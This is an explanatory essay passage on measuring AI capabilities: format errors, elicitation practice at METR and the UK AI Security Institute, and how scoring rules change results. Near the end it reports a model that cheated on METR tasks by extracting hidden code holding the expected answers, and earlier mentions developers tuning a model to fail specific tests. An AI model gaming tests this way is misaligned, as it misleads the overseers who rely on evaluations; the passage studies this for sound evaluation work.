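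This criticism is fair when someone reports the forced-choice result as what the model does, but the result still matters because some users can obtain more from the model than others. If each reply has a 2% chance of containing the right answer, a chemist who can recognise it could ask 100 times and have an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing it at least once. A beginner who can't tell right from wrong would gain little from the same 100 replies. Knowledge that only a trained probe reveals is even harder to obtain, because reading it requires the model's weights and labelled answers.

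The right score in the chemistry example depends on its use. A company whose software can read only the JSON form should use the 30%, because that is how often the model will give it a usable correct answer. Someone who wants to know how much chemistry the model can state should use the 48%. The corrected multiple-choice score of 60% is an estimate of how much the model can at least recognise.

Researchers disagree about whether to count format errors against a model. Sinha and colleagues tried to minimise these errors but still counted them as a limitation of the model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format is an important ability, but argue that it should not distort measurements of other abilities, such as factual knowledge. Both positions are sensible, since the first is about how a model performs under given rules and the second is about the knowledge it contains.

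A model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure may still know every step. METR counts ethical refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of further training would probably remove them.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Governments and AI developers test whether models could help with serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. A success shows that the model has the capability, but a failure shows only that this prompt, with these tools and this number of attempts, was not enough. A set of failures therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do, while deciding whether the model is safe to release requires an upper bound.

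Repeating the same prompt doesn't distinguish a format failure from missing knowledge. If a model fails 30 independent attempts, its success rate with that prompt is probably below 10%, because a model with a 10% success rate would fail all 30 only about 4% of the time. But those attempts don't measure how often it would succeed with a better prompt or a working tool.

For this reason, evaluators work on what they call elicitation, or getting the best performance they can out of a model. METR's guidelines are meant to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, because a thief could retrain a stolen model and millions of users could try different prompts. METR also wants to guard against a developer who adjusts a model to fail the test's specific tasks while keeping most of the relevant abilities. It recommends giving the model at least basic training in following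 instructions and using tools before testing.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, warns in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that testers who skip this work may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training computation would have. Its checklist tells researchers to find and fix egregious failures and to try every prompting technique that might help. The institute also uses such experiments to estimate what attackers with different levels of expertise, prompting skill and computing power could obtain. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, includes elicitation experiments and debugging among the steps of an automated evaluation.

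Low-budget tests could also lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to an AI Security Institute briefing summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

Fixing spurious failures doesn't always change the result much. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. According to a comment in the discussion *tdko's shortform*, GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes and could have reached 161 without spurious failures, an increase of 18%.

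With a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of scoring rule made far more difference. METR (2026) found that the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, the horizon was about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. An examiner has the same kinds of choice with unreadable replies. The wording of the instructions may also have mattered, because METR believes that wording can affect how often a model cheats.

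Counting cheating as failure can underestimate what the model can do, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with software skills it didn't show. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.
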